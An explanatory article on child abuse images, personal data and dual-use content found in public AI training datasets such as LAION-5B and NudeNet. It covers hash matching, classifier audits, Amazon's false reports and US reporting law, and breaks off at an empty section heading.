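# Harmful material in public AI training datasets, and whether to release the data in full

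## What public training datasets are and what harmful material gets into them

A training dataset, or corpus, is the text, images or other data that an AI model learns from. The largest ones come from the open web, because few other sources hold enough material. A language model may learn from trillions of words, and an image generator from billions of captioned pictures. Most companies keep their datasets private, but some research groups and nonprofits publish theirs so that anyone can train on them or check their contents. People checking these datasets have found child sexual abuse images, identity documents, working passwords, and technical material that could help someone cause mass harm. Whoever publishes such a dataset has to decide what to remove, how to find it, and whether to release the rest to everyone.

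### From web page to dataset

Most public web datasets start from data collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and posts the result, called a web crawl, about once a month. Its August 2026 crawl, gathered in two weeks, contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

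Raw crawls make poor training material, since much of a web page is menus, adverts and code. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) covers seven of the most popular open text datasets, all built from Common Crawl. Their makers all extracted the text from each page, used simple rules to discard some of it (such as text that was too short or in the wrong language), removed duplicates, and then used a machine-learning classifier to select the better documents.

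FineWeb, a text dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, is a full-scale example of these steps. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the text, dropped pages whose addresses appeared on a blocklist of adult sites, and kept pages that a language detector scored at 0.65 or more for English. Filters for quality and repetition then reduced the data to about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Removing near-duplicates (documents roughly 75% alike) within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and further rules brought the published dataset down to 15 trillion. Penedo and colleagues judged their choices by training small models on the output and comparing test scores. Of the steps listed here, only the blocklist directly addresses harmful content, and it checks only a page's web address.

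The best-known image example is LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the nonprofit LAION released in March 2022. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers and researchers built the dataset. They searched Common Crawl's metadata for image tags with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. About 300 cheap cloud machines then downloaded the images, at a rate of 50 billion every four to six months.

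LAION then filtered the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a caption each into a long list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, measures how well the picture and caption match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which removed around 90% of the 50 billion candidates.

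A CLIP score measures only how well a caption matches its image, so a scanned passport captioned "passport" should pass the filter more easily than a landscape with a garbled caption. LAION also used CLIP to look for illegal images and remove them. It mostly tagged sexual or otherwise offensive images and left them in, so that researchers could study them and users could do their own filtering.

### Links or the content itself

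LAION distributed LAION-5B as a list of links to pictures, without the pictures themselves. Each row holds a web address, the caption, the image's dimensions, the CLIP score, and estimates of whether the picture has a watermark and whether it is unsafe to view at work. To get the pictures, users run a program that visits every address and saves what it finds. *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, a questionnaire that the dataset's makers filled in about it, estimates that the whole download takes seven days on ten machines. Hugging Face hosts the text of FineWeb itself, so users who download that dataset get the content directly.

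Someone who has only LAION-5B's table of links has no abuse images on disk, although the table may link to some. Downloading the linked images would put those on disk too. When a website deletes a picture, people who use a link list later can't get it from that site, but anyone who already downloaded it still has a copy. If a dataset includes the text itself, deleting the original web page doesn't change the dataset.

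Links also stop working. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the LAION-5B addresses his team checked had gone offline. Two groups that download the same list a year apart therefore train on different data, and a later auditor cannot see everything that a model learned from. This makes results harder to reproduce, but it gives the people in the deleted pictures modest protection from anyone who tries to download them later.

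Publishers of link lists have sometimes argued that they are not responsible for files they don't host. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of LAION replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators were "not hosting any of these images". This describes the files accurately but is less convincing as a defence, because LAION collected the address, captioned it and supplied the tool that fetches the image.

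### Why nobody looks

One person viewing an image every second would need about 184 years to see 5.8 billion images without a break, or about 800 years working eight-hour shifts 250 days a year. Reading FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens at five tokens a second, a brisk reading speed, would take about 95,000 years without a break.

At one image a second, eight hundred people could in principle view LAION-5B in a year. A large company could afford to pay them, but LAION's contributors were unpaid. Schuhmann and colleagues call human control "intractable" at this scale. In *LAION-5B*, the post that announced the release, Beaumont (2022) described the dataset as "uncurated" and warned that links might lead to disturbing content. People did check the classifier that tagged unsafe images. Beaumont reports that it agreed with human labels 96% of the time on a test set of 3,000 images, about one for every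 two million in the dataset. A 4% error rate across the whole dataset would mean 234 million wrong tags, but the true number is probably different because the test set was balanced between safe and unsafe images, while the classifier tagged only about 3% of the dataset as unsafe. Viewing just that 3%, some 175 million images, would take one person 24 working years at the same rate.

Spot checks do little to find rare material. Thiel's audit, published in December 2023, confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images behind LAION-5B's links, about one in 5.8 million. A person who viewed one random image a second throughout each working day would come across an abuse image about once every 200 working days. Thiel told Hendrix that the problem also remained a rumour for so long because the law bars researchers from looking for such images and requires anyone who stumbles on one to report it. His team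 submitted web addresses to outside scanning services and left the viewing to an organisation permitted to do it.

### What later datasets and models inherit

A derived dataset is made by filtering or extending an earlier one, and it inherits whatever the earlier filters missed. LAION made two subsets of LAION-5B, one of 170 million high-resolution images and one of 120 million images that a model rated as attractive. Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. *GneissWeb* (2025) also starts from FineWeb, and it notes that the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu learned from ratings written by a language model. *FineWeb2* (2025) starts from the 60% of extracted text left out of FineWeb because it did not score as English.

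Datasets can share contents even when neither was built from the other. DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links released in 2023, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same web crawls. Removing a link from LAION-5B does not remove it from CommonPool.

Developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of LAION's data, according to Hong and colleagues. Thiel estimated that developers had probably built thousands more models on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. LAION had strongly advised against this kind of use in the questionnaire, which states that nobody should put a model into production using the dataset as it stands. But the advice was not binding, because the dataset's CC-BY-4.0 licence allows commercial use.

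### Three kinds of harmful material

Material in training datasets can be harmful for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response, so "harmful content" is too loose a category to act on.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of the sexual abuse of children. Most countries make it illegal to possess. *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, states that every online sharing traumatises the victim again. The file's existence and circulation therefore cause harm whatever the downloader intends, and no research benefit from including the file offsets that harm. It is less clear how possession laws treat someone who unknowingly holds a thousand such images among nearly six billion. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure.

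Personal data and credentials can harm particular people. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a face, an address or a passport number. A credential is a password or access key that logs in to a service. Holding either is often lawful, and how much harm an item does can depend on where it appears. People post CVs for employers to read, but strangers can now collect them in bulk through CommonPool, which Hong and colleagues estimate includes at least 136,000 images of CVs. Someone whose password leaks can end the danger by changing it, but nobody can change their date of birth and hardly anyone can change their face.

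Dual-use content is scientific or technical material with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is useful to vaccine developers and, conceivably, to someone who wants to start an epidemic. The danger comes from what the material helps people do, whether they read it or ask a model that has learned from it, rather than from harm to anyone who appears in it. How much it helps depends on what the person already knew and could easily find elsewhere, so the danger is rarely clear from a single document alone, and reasonable experts will disagree about large parts of the literature.

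No single rule works for every type of harmful material. Deleting everything of a given type is right for CSAM, and partly practicable because child protection organisations keep lists of known images. But deleting all personal data would remove every news story and encyclopaedia entry about a living person, and deleting all dual-use content would remove much of biology and chemistry. Removing items when someone complains suits a person who finds their own CV, but it is useless against dual-use content, which has no one to complain, and it is cruel to ask this of an abuse victim. Restricting the dataset to approved researchers may be sensible for virology, but approval by a dataset's publisher does not make it legal to hold abuse images.

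Some items belong to more than one kind. Thiel found many intimate pictures in LAION-5B whose subjects probably never wanted them distributed. Such a picture is a grave breach of privacy, and if the person shown is 17, it is likely to be CSAM as well. A viewer often cannot tell whether the person is an adult.

### The dilemma of full release

Full release means publishing the training data so that anyone can download, copy and share it. Publishing only a list of links is slightly less than full release, but someone with ten machines could download the linked files in about a week.

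The first argument for full release is that it lets outsiders repeat experiments and inspect the data. Schuhmann and colleagues used 400 million LAION pairs to repeat OpenAI's work on CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had kept private. On a standard image-recognition test, their smallest model scored 62.9%, against 63.3% for OpenAI's. Outsiders could not have run that comparison without a public dataset. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he expected other image generators to have the same problem to varying degrees. Some evidence suggests he was right about closed data. Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse items in its own training data during 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon says it set its scanner to flag too much and that a high percentage were false alarms,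 according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). No outsider can open the dataset to find out how many.

However, copies spread and nobody can recall them. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including half a million times in a single month. LAION withdrew LAION-5B on the day of Thiel's report and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it, but could not make anyone comply. LAION (2024) then published Re-LAION-5B, a corrected version with 2,236 suspect links removed. A publisher can release withheld data later but cannot undo a release. But when data is withheld, flaws that outsiders would have caught stay in it and pass into the models.

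The same feature can often be used both to protect people and to harm them. LAION ran a public search page for LAION-5B, partly so that people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that a stranger could use the same page to gather information about somebody else. The page has since gone offline, but its code is public and people can still run it on their own computers.

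## Finding known abusive images with hash matching

Abuse images are easier to search for than the other harmful material in web datasets, because the same pictures keep turning up. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files people and companies send in. Companies reported 29.4 million images to NCMEC in 2025, of which only 13.9 million were distinct. Dataset builders can therefore catch many abuse images by checking every picture against a list of images that child protection staff have already examined. The list holds short codes computed from those images, called hashes, so the builders never need to possess the originals.

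### Exact and approximate fingerprints

A hash function is a program that turns a file into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash.

Matching with a cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, finds only exact copies of a known file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so false matches are not a practical worry. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so this method misses copies that a website has shrunk, saved at lower quality or stamped with a logo.

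A perceptual hash function gives similar hashes to pictures that look alike. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, gives a simplified example. The function converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness in each square, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average of all 25 and a 0 for each darker one. The 25 digits, read in order, are the hash.

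Resizing a picture hardly affects which squares are bright, so a resized copy gets the same digits or nearly the same. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their digits differ and declares a match if the count is at or below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold matches more heavily altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures. There are only about 34 million possible strings of 25 ones and zeros, so in a collection of a billion pictures, about 30 would share each string on average. Real systems use much longer hashes.

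In 2009, Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that companies most often use to detect abuse images. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), PhotoDNA first converts the picture to greyscale and resizes it to 400 by 400 pixels. It then divides the picture into squares and measures how sharply light turns to dark in each one. This gives a list of numbers that takes up 1,152 bits. Microsoft has not published how it compares two such lists, but researchers usually use the Euclidean distance, which means subtracting one list from the other number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Two pictures match if the distance is below a set threshold.

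Comparing perceptual hashes shows whether two pictures look alike, but not what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Likewise, a new photograph of a child whose earlier pictures are on a list will usually not match.

### The lists

NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, they were sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse material and gets it taken offline, also keeps a list, as do some others.

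Getting access to hash lists can be hard. Ofcom notes that private organisations run most of them and may charge for access, set conditions, or prefer not to be associated with an applicant. A large company can deal with these obstacles more easily than a group of volunteers. Microsoft offers PhotoDNA as an online service, which lets a user submit a picture's web address without holding a list.

Lists are also hard to check for mistakes, since checking would usually mean looking at pictures that are illegal to possess. Publishing the hashes wouldn't help much and would be risky, because researchers have partly reconstructed pictures from their perceptual hashes. Switching to a better hash function is difficult too, as the new hashes would have to be computed from the original pictures, which not every list's operator keeps. Thiel told Hendrix that matching would be more thorough if the child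 protection organisations found the computing power to make perceptual hashes of every image they hold, which suggests that they have only exact hashes for some images.

### How often perceptual hashes go wrong

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* calls it a myth that hash matching is immature or unreliable. A 2023 European Commission report put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion.

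Two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium traced that number to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. The same number appears in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA was finished. The number may have been a design target that people came to repeat as a test result, though nobody has shown this.

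In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, the cryptographers Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used leaked PhotoDNA code to hash 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every photograph with every other. At least 4,629 were duplicates or near-duplicates that should have matched. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of these and wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. At 175, it missed 17.8% and wrongly matched 32 pairs. Earlier researchers had recommended thresholds in this range, reporting that these caught more than 99% of copies with no false matches.

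The test has some weaknesses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted two photographs in nearly the same pose as copies, but perceptual hashes are meant mainly to match altered versions of a single photograph, so the miss rate for ordinary resized copies may well be lower. The celebrity portraits are mostly frontal and so resemble one another more than pictures on the web generally do, and a set of pictures without people produced no false matches. They also could not test real abuse images, because no organisation that holds them had agreed to help.

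The false match rate is much higher per picture than per comparison. The 202,599 photographs make about 20 billion pairs, so one wrong match at the strict threshold is a rate of 1 in 20 billion comparisons, not very far from the official figure. But a scanner compares each picture with a whole list. With a list of 12.1 million entries, that rate becomes about 1 in 1,700 pictures, and the looser threshold gives about 1 in 50. These rates would apply only if the dataset and the list both consisted entirely of face portraits, and a single wrong match is weak evidence for any rate. A general web dataset should produce far fewer false matches. Still, adding hashes to a list catches more abuse images and also produces a few more false matches.

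### Classifiers for images on no list

Hash matching cannot find pictures that nobody has reported yet, so a dataset's maker needs an image classifier to find them. This is a model trained on many labelled examples to score how likely a picture is to belong to a category. The maker picks a cut-off score and removes every picture above it. The classifier will flag some harmless pictures and miss some harmful ones, and there is no list to check doubtful cases against.

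Thorn, an American child safety nonprofit, has built a classifier specifically for abuse images. Makers of public datasets have tended to use general detectors of nudity and sexual content, which are easier to get. These detectors don't measure age, which distinguishes abuse images from legal pornography. LAION's search for illegal images used CLIP to compare each picture with a set of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that the search undoubtedly removed some material, but that such a model doesn't really learn the legal concept of being under age.

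LAION put too much trust in its classifier for unsafe images. Schuhmann and colleagues reported that the safety tags hid almost all the unsafe results on the dataset's search page, and this made them confident that a model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. But a search page shows only what people search for, so it can look clean while thousands of links to unsafe images remain in the dataset.

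*MONET* (2026), a more recent image dataset, first dropped 1.29 million images that were missing from LAION's corrected list. It then used three detectors of sexual content, two public and one of its own, and deleted any image that at least one of them flagged. The detectors tend to fail on different pictures, so together they miss less but produce more false positives. This step removed another 1.19 million images, about 1% of the collection. A final check of the 100 nearest neighbours of a few sexual images found nothing harmful. That result is reassuring about ordinary pornography but is very weak evidence about abuse images, which may be rarer than one in a million.

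### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

Thiel's audit combined both kinds of hash with a classifier. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), it started with a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had noticed a link in LAION-5B with a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. Others were sceptical, including Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for such material and had found none. The Stanford team's first sample, sent to PhotoDNA, also produced no matches.

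In about September 2023, the team began searching more methodically. The PhotoDNA service accepted five requests a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. Even checking the 3% that LAION's classifier had tagged as unsafe would have taken more than a year. The team therefore began with the items that the classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes four methods: perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, a search for similar images, and classifiers. The researchers submitted web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material. C3P's staff picked out false matches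 and marked the pictures in which they could not tell the person's age.

The team then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones. C3P's check mattered here because a harmless image wrongly included among the confirmed ones would have filled the results with irrelevant images. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team also checked with PhotoDNA. The team ran Thorn's classifier on those without a match and sent the highest-scoring items to C3P.

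Finally, the team compared a list of cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with the exact fingerprints that LAION had recorded for its images. This method misses an image if even one pixel has changed, and Thiel didn't consider it the most desirable, but it can identify images that are no longer online.

The audit flagged 3,226 dataset entries as suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The other 2,218 are not necessarily false alarms. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and some of the rest may have gone offline or been impossible to judge. The more reliable count is therefore 1,008.

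Both numbers are probably too low. The audit gives four reasons: hash lists are incomplete, pictures disappear from the web, the researchers had no access to LAION's original images, and classifiers of unsafe content make mistakes. Classifier mistakes also affected where the researchers looked, because the search started among items that LAION's classifier had scored as highly unsafe. An abuse image that it had rated as safe would have been found only if it resembled one already confirmed or was an exact copy of a listed one. This starting point partly explains why, as Thiel told Hendrix, most of the abuse images had scored above 90% on LAION's unsafe scale.

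If the 30% of links that were dead had led to abuse images as often as the live ones did, the true count would be about 43% higher, which fits Thiel's estimate of 30 to 50%. His gut feeling was that the total could be two to five times what he found. Nobody can test this now because many of the images are gone.

LAION could have found more known abuse images than Thiel's team did, because it had every picture while building the dataset, before links began to break. Thiel also said that LAION could have removed all of them had it consulted a child safety organisation, which is too strong because perceptual hashes miss some altered copies.

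### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult websites, and researchers use it to train classifiers that detect nudity. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that image matching and manual review had found nearly 680 pictures in the dataset that the charity knows or suspects are abuse or exploitation material, or that are otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims.

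A website for sharing academic data had offered the collection for download since June 2019. C3P sent its administrators a removal notice, and the identified pictures are no longer available there. By then C3P could find more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the pictures and 29 the classifier. Unlike people who held only LAION's links, anyone who had downloaded the collection had the abuse images on their own computer. Most had presumably downloaded it to help filter out sexual content.

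NudeNet had about one such picture in every 1,000. LAION-5B had one validated abuse image in every 5.8 million, or one suspected image in every 1.8 million. Taken at face value, the rate in NudeNet was 1,800 to 5,600 times higher.

But NudeNet, unlike LAION-5B, consists largely of nude and sexual pictures. A fairer comparison would use only the roughly 175 million LAION images that the classifier tagged as unsafe. If all of Thiel's finds had been among those, the density there would be one validated image in 174,000, or one suspected image in 54,000. NudeNet's density would then be roughly 50 to 170 times higher.

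The counts also measure different things. C3P's 680 includes suspected and "otherwise harmful" pictures, while Thiel's 1,008 includes only validated abuse images. C3P had NudeNet's complete files and staff who could look at them, whereas Thiel's team checked a sample of links, nearly a third of which were dead. But C3P did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about, so its count is probably low too. Collections of sexual images seem to carry a far higher risk per picture than general web crawls, but the counts are not comparable enough to justify quoting an exact ratio.

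### Amazon's million reports

Amazon has run hash matching on more training data than anyone else who has published results. In 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web and removed every match before training its models. It reported each match to NCMEC, as US law requires when companies become aware of apparent abuse material, and filed 1,098,047 of these reports that year.

The first public account of these reports was misleading. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies how companies report such material, points out that NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for very different reasons.

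Bloomberg's investigation of 29 January 2026 found that all of Amazon's reports came from comparing training data with hashes of known abuse images, and none concerned AI-generated images. Amazon admitted that its deliberately loose threshold had produced many false matches. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, complained that the reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from, so her staff could do nothing with them, according to the full article in The Star. Amazon replied that it didn't have those details because of how it had sourced the data.

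In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn first took the news to mean that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of real abuse images. The next day she added NCMEC's reply that the reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, and that NCMEC had learned only the week before that many of the reports were false matches.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published on 31 March 2026, gives a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. NCMEC lists Amazon's reports separately and says that they contained no actionable information. Other companies filed more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data.

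In April Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about the reports. Amazon (2026) replied on 22 April that its staff had since reviewed the matches, confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and found the other 99.60% to be false positives. It had retracted those 1,093,671 reports. Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them, and said it had added further filters to its detection system.

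These results depend on Amazon's own review. NCMEC had received no files, so it could not have checked the original matches, and a low count makes Amazon's training data look cleaner. But the review also shows that Amazon sent NCMEC a million worthless reports, which reflects badly on the company. The number of confirmed images is also plausible. If "billions" means five billion, Amazon found one abuse image in every 1.1 million items, about the same rate as in LAION-5B if Thiel's highest estimate was right.

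According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the company's photo storage service also matches hashes, but human reviewers verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images that year. For training data, human review came only after the reports had been sent.

### Why most matches can be false

Amazon's million false matches don't necessarily mean its detector was very poor. If it scanned five billion items, it wrongly flagged about one in every 4,600. But real abuse images are much rarer than that, so false matches would far outnumber real ones.

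For example, if a dataset of one billion images contained 5,000 abuse images, a detector that catches 90% of them would flag 4,500. The number of harmless images it also flags would depend on its false-match rate. Precision is the share of all flagged images that really are abuse images.

| False-match rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | about 1,000,000 | 0.45% |
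| 1 in 100,000 | 4,500 | about 10,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 82% |

If a detector wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand, more than 99% of its alarms are false. Amazon's precision was 0.40%, close to the table's top row. Precision depends as much on how rare abuse images are as on the detector. At the density that Thiel validated in LAION-5B, a billion images would contain only about 170 abuse images, and precision in the bottom row would fall from 82% to about 13%.

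Whether low precision is a problem depends on what happens to the flagged images. In the top row, deleting them all removes about 0.1% of the dataset, which hardly matters for training. *MONET* removed ten times that share with its detectors of sexual content. A loose threshold is sensible for deletion, because a false match removes one ordinary picture, while a miss leaves an abuse image in circulation.

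A loose threshold suits deletion better than reporting, because somebody has to act on each report. Amazon used a loose threshold and reported every match. It could have kept that threshold and had people check the matches first. At ten seconds a picture, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 17 months to check the million or so flagged images in the top row. That is a small expense for a company of Amazon's size, although the work is unpleasant and the law limits who may do it.

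A publisher could also reduce the number of flagged images by running a second, different hash function on them and keeping the flag only on those that match on both. If each function falsely matched 1 in 1,000 harmless images and their mistakes were unrelated, about one harmless image in a million would match on both. In practice the reduction will be smaller because the functions will share some mistakes, for instance on nearly featureless images, which Ofcom says are more prone to false matches.

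The second test also misses real cases. A detector that catches 90% of the 5,000 abuse images in the dataset misses 500. Requiring a match from a second such detector raises that to 950, again assuming unrelated mistakes, so a publisher who deletes only images flagged by both leaves more abuse images in the dataset. It makes more sense to delete everything the first test flags and use the second only to decide what to report. The dataset would still contain the 500 missed images and every abuse image that was not on a list.

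## Reporting abusive images without viewing or keeping them

When a scan finds a match, someone has to remove the image from the dataset and tell the authorities without breaking the laws that ban the image. What they may do depends on who they are. US law requires an online service to keep what it reports for a year, but a private researcher who knowingly keeps the same file that long is probably committing a crime.

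### What to do after a match

The steps below suit most people who publish or audit a dataset. Anyone who can should get a lawyer's advice before the first scan, because they will have to make difficult decisions within hours of a match.

1. Leave the item closed. Do not view the image, follow its link, copy it or send it to a colleague for a second opinion. Write down its web address, the dataset's name and version, the row or file name, the hash and the date.
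2. Stop giving it out. A maintainer should take the affected files offline and pause any training run that uses them, but delete nothing before working out step 4. An auditor should stop sharing any copy they hold.
3. Report it to the national body. This is NCMEC in the United States, C3P in Canada and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.
4. Preserve only what the law requires. An online service with a legal duty to report must hold the reported material securely for a year. Most other people should keep the written record from step 1 and ask the police what to do with the file.
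5. Tell the people who maintain and host the dataset. This should happen in private, because a public list of addresses would lead others to the pictures, and it should happen soon (LAION complained of late notice from the Stanford team). The national body may do it on the finder's behalf, as C3P did with NudeNet.

Step 1 is difficult because most matches from a loose detector are false, which makes people want to open one and check. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly access an abuse image with intent to view it, and someone who clicks on a flagged link may struggle to show that they had a different intent. Thiel's team avoided the problem by leaving the viewing to C3P. Few organisations can take on that role. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation is one of only a few charities in the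 world with a licence to search for such material.

### What a useful report contains

The most important item in a report is the web address the image came from. With it, child protection staff can ask the website to take the picture down, and police can try to find out who posted it. From a hash alone, they can learn that a picture they already know about is still on the web, but not where. NCMEC could not act on Amazon's million reports because they lacked source addresses.

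A detailed report can help police protect children. In a case described in Google's *What is CSAM?*, Google reported images taken in a classroom that seemed to come from the account holder, and police then identified and protected two children. Makers of web datasets have no account holder to name, so they have to report the image's web address instead. Datasets published as lists of links already include it. Makers of datasets that hold the images should keep the source address of every item, even if they don't publish it, because they cannot work it out later from the picture.

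A good report also includes the date of the crawl, the hash and its type, the list it matched, and whether anyone qualified has confirmed the match. Readers need to know the type of match because an exact match with a reviewed list is strong evidence, while a loose perceptual match is weak evidence.

Pfefferkorn notes that NCMEC's interface for automated reports has no specific field for a PhotoDNA match or a perceptual hash. Companies can put these details in a free-text box, and she drafted two sentences Amazon could have used there to explain its reports. NCMEC told her that it had begun a multi-year rebuild of its reporting systems, but that companies would still decide what to put in their reports.

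### Who has to report

NCMEC is right that it cannot require companies to include details in their reports. Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires companies to report but lets them choose whether to include the images, web addresses and most other details, so a company can comply with nearly empty reports.

The federal duty to report applies only to a "provider", meaning an electronic communication service or a remote computing service (roughly, a business that carries people's messages or stores and processes their data). Amazon qualifies, and a site that hosts other people's datasets probably does too. An independent auditor, or a university team that puts its dataset on someone else's server, probably does not. The duty is therefore narrower than Thiel described when he told Hendrix that anyone who stumbles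 on an abuse image has to report it.

A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. It is not always clear whether a hash match counts as actual knowledge. A company would find it hard to deny knowledge after an exact match with an image on NCMEC's list, but a match from a scanner set as loosely as Amazon's is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

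According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, companies need not monitor or scan content, but one that knowingly fails to report abusive images faces a fine. For a first offence, the maximum is $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. Scanning training data therefore exposes a company to duties and possible fines that it would avoid by not scanning. Some companies scan anyway, for moral reasons or to protect their reputations, but the statute doesn't encourage it.

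The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended the period for which providers must preserve reported material from 90 days to one year. They must store it securely and limit who can see it. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* shows that the law protects providers from lawsuits and prosecution for reporting and preserving the material, unless they act maliciously, recklessly or otherwise improperly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the REPORT Act extended similar protection to NCMEC's contractors.

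An auditor who is neither a provider nor a NCMEC contractor has no duty to report and no such protection.

### Why an auditor can keep almost nothing

Counsel Stack's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography* reproduces section 2252A, the broader of two overlapping federal offences. Anyone who knowingly possesses an abuse image can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the child was under 12. Knowingly distributing one carries a sentence of 5 to 20 years.

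The word "knowingly" protects most people who downloaded NudeNet without suspecting anything. It would protect them much less if they learned what the files contain, for example from C3P's announcement, and kept their copy. Auditors are less protected from the start, because the purpose of an audit is to find out what the files contain.

Both offences have a very narrow defence for people who come across a few images. Under the older offence, whose wording the research group TRAC reproduces, the person must have had fewer than three items. They must have promptly and in good faith either taken reasonable steps to destroy the images or reported them to a law enforcement agency and given it access. They must not have kept a copy or let anyone else see one.

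Someone who unpacked all of NudeNet would have had nearly 680 suspect pictures, more than 200 times the limit. The defence also covers only possession, not passing the files on. Read literally, it would fail for a researcher who sent even one image to a charity for checking, because a charity is not a law enforcement agency. Thiel's team sent addresses and never needed the defence. This is a good reason to audit through links where a dataset has them, but it doesn't help someone checking a dataset that holds the images themselves.

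*When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects a person who privately possesses AI-generated abusive images at home, if the images depict no real person. The ruling is of little help to a dataset's publisher, who distributes files to the public and cannot tell from a hash or a classifier score whether the child in an image is real.

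Prosecutors have good reason to want a strict rule. If claiming to do research were a sufficient defense, offenders would claim it, and courts would have to work out who was lying. A limit of two images is easy to apply. But the limit also means that outside auditors need a scanning service that accepts web addresses, a partner such as C3P, and usually a university or company willing to accept the legal risk. Volunteers rarely have all of these.

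### The developer who lost his Google account

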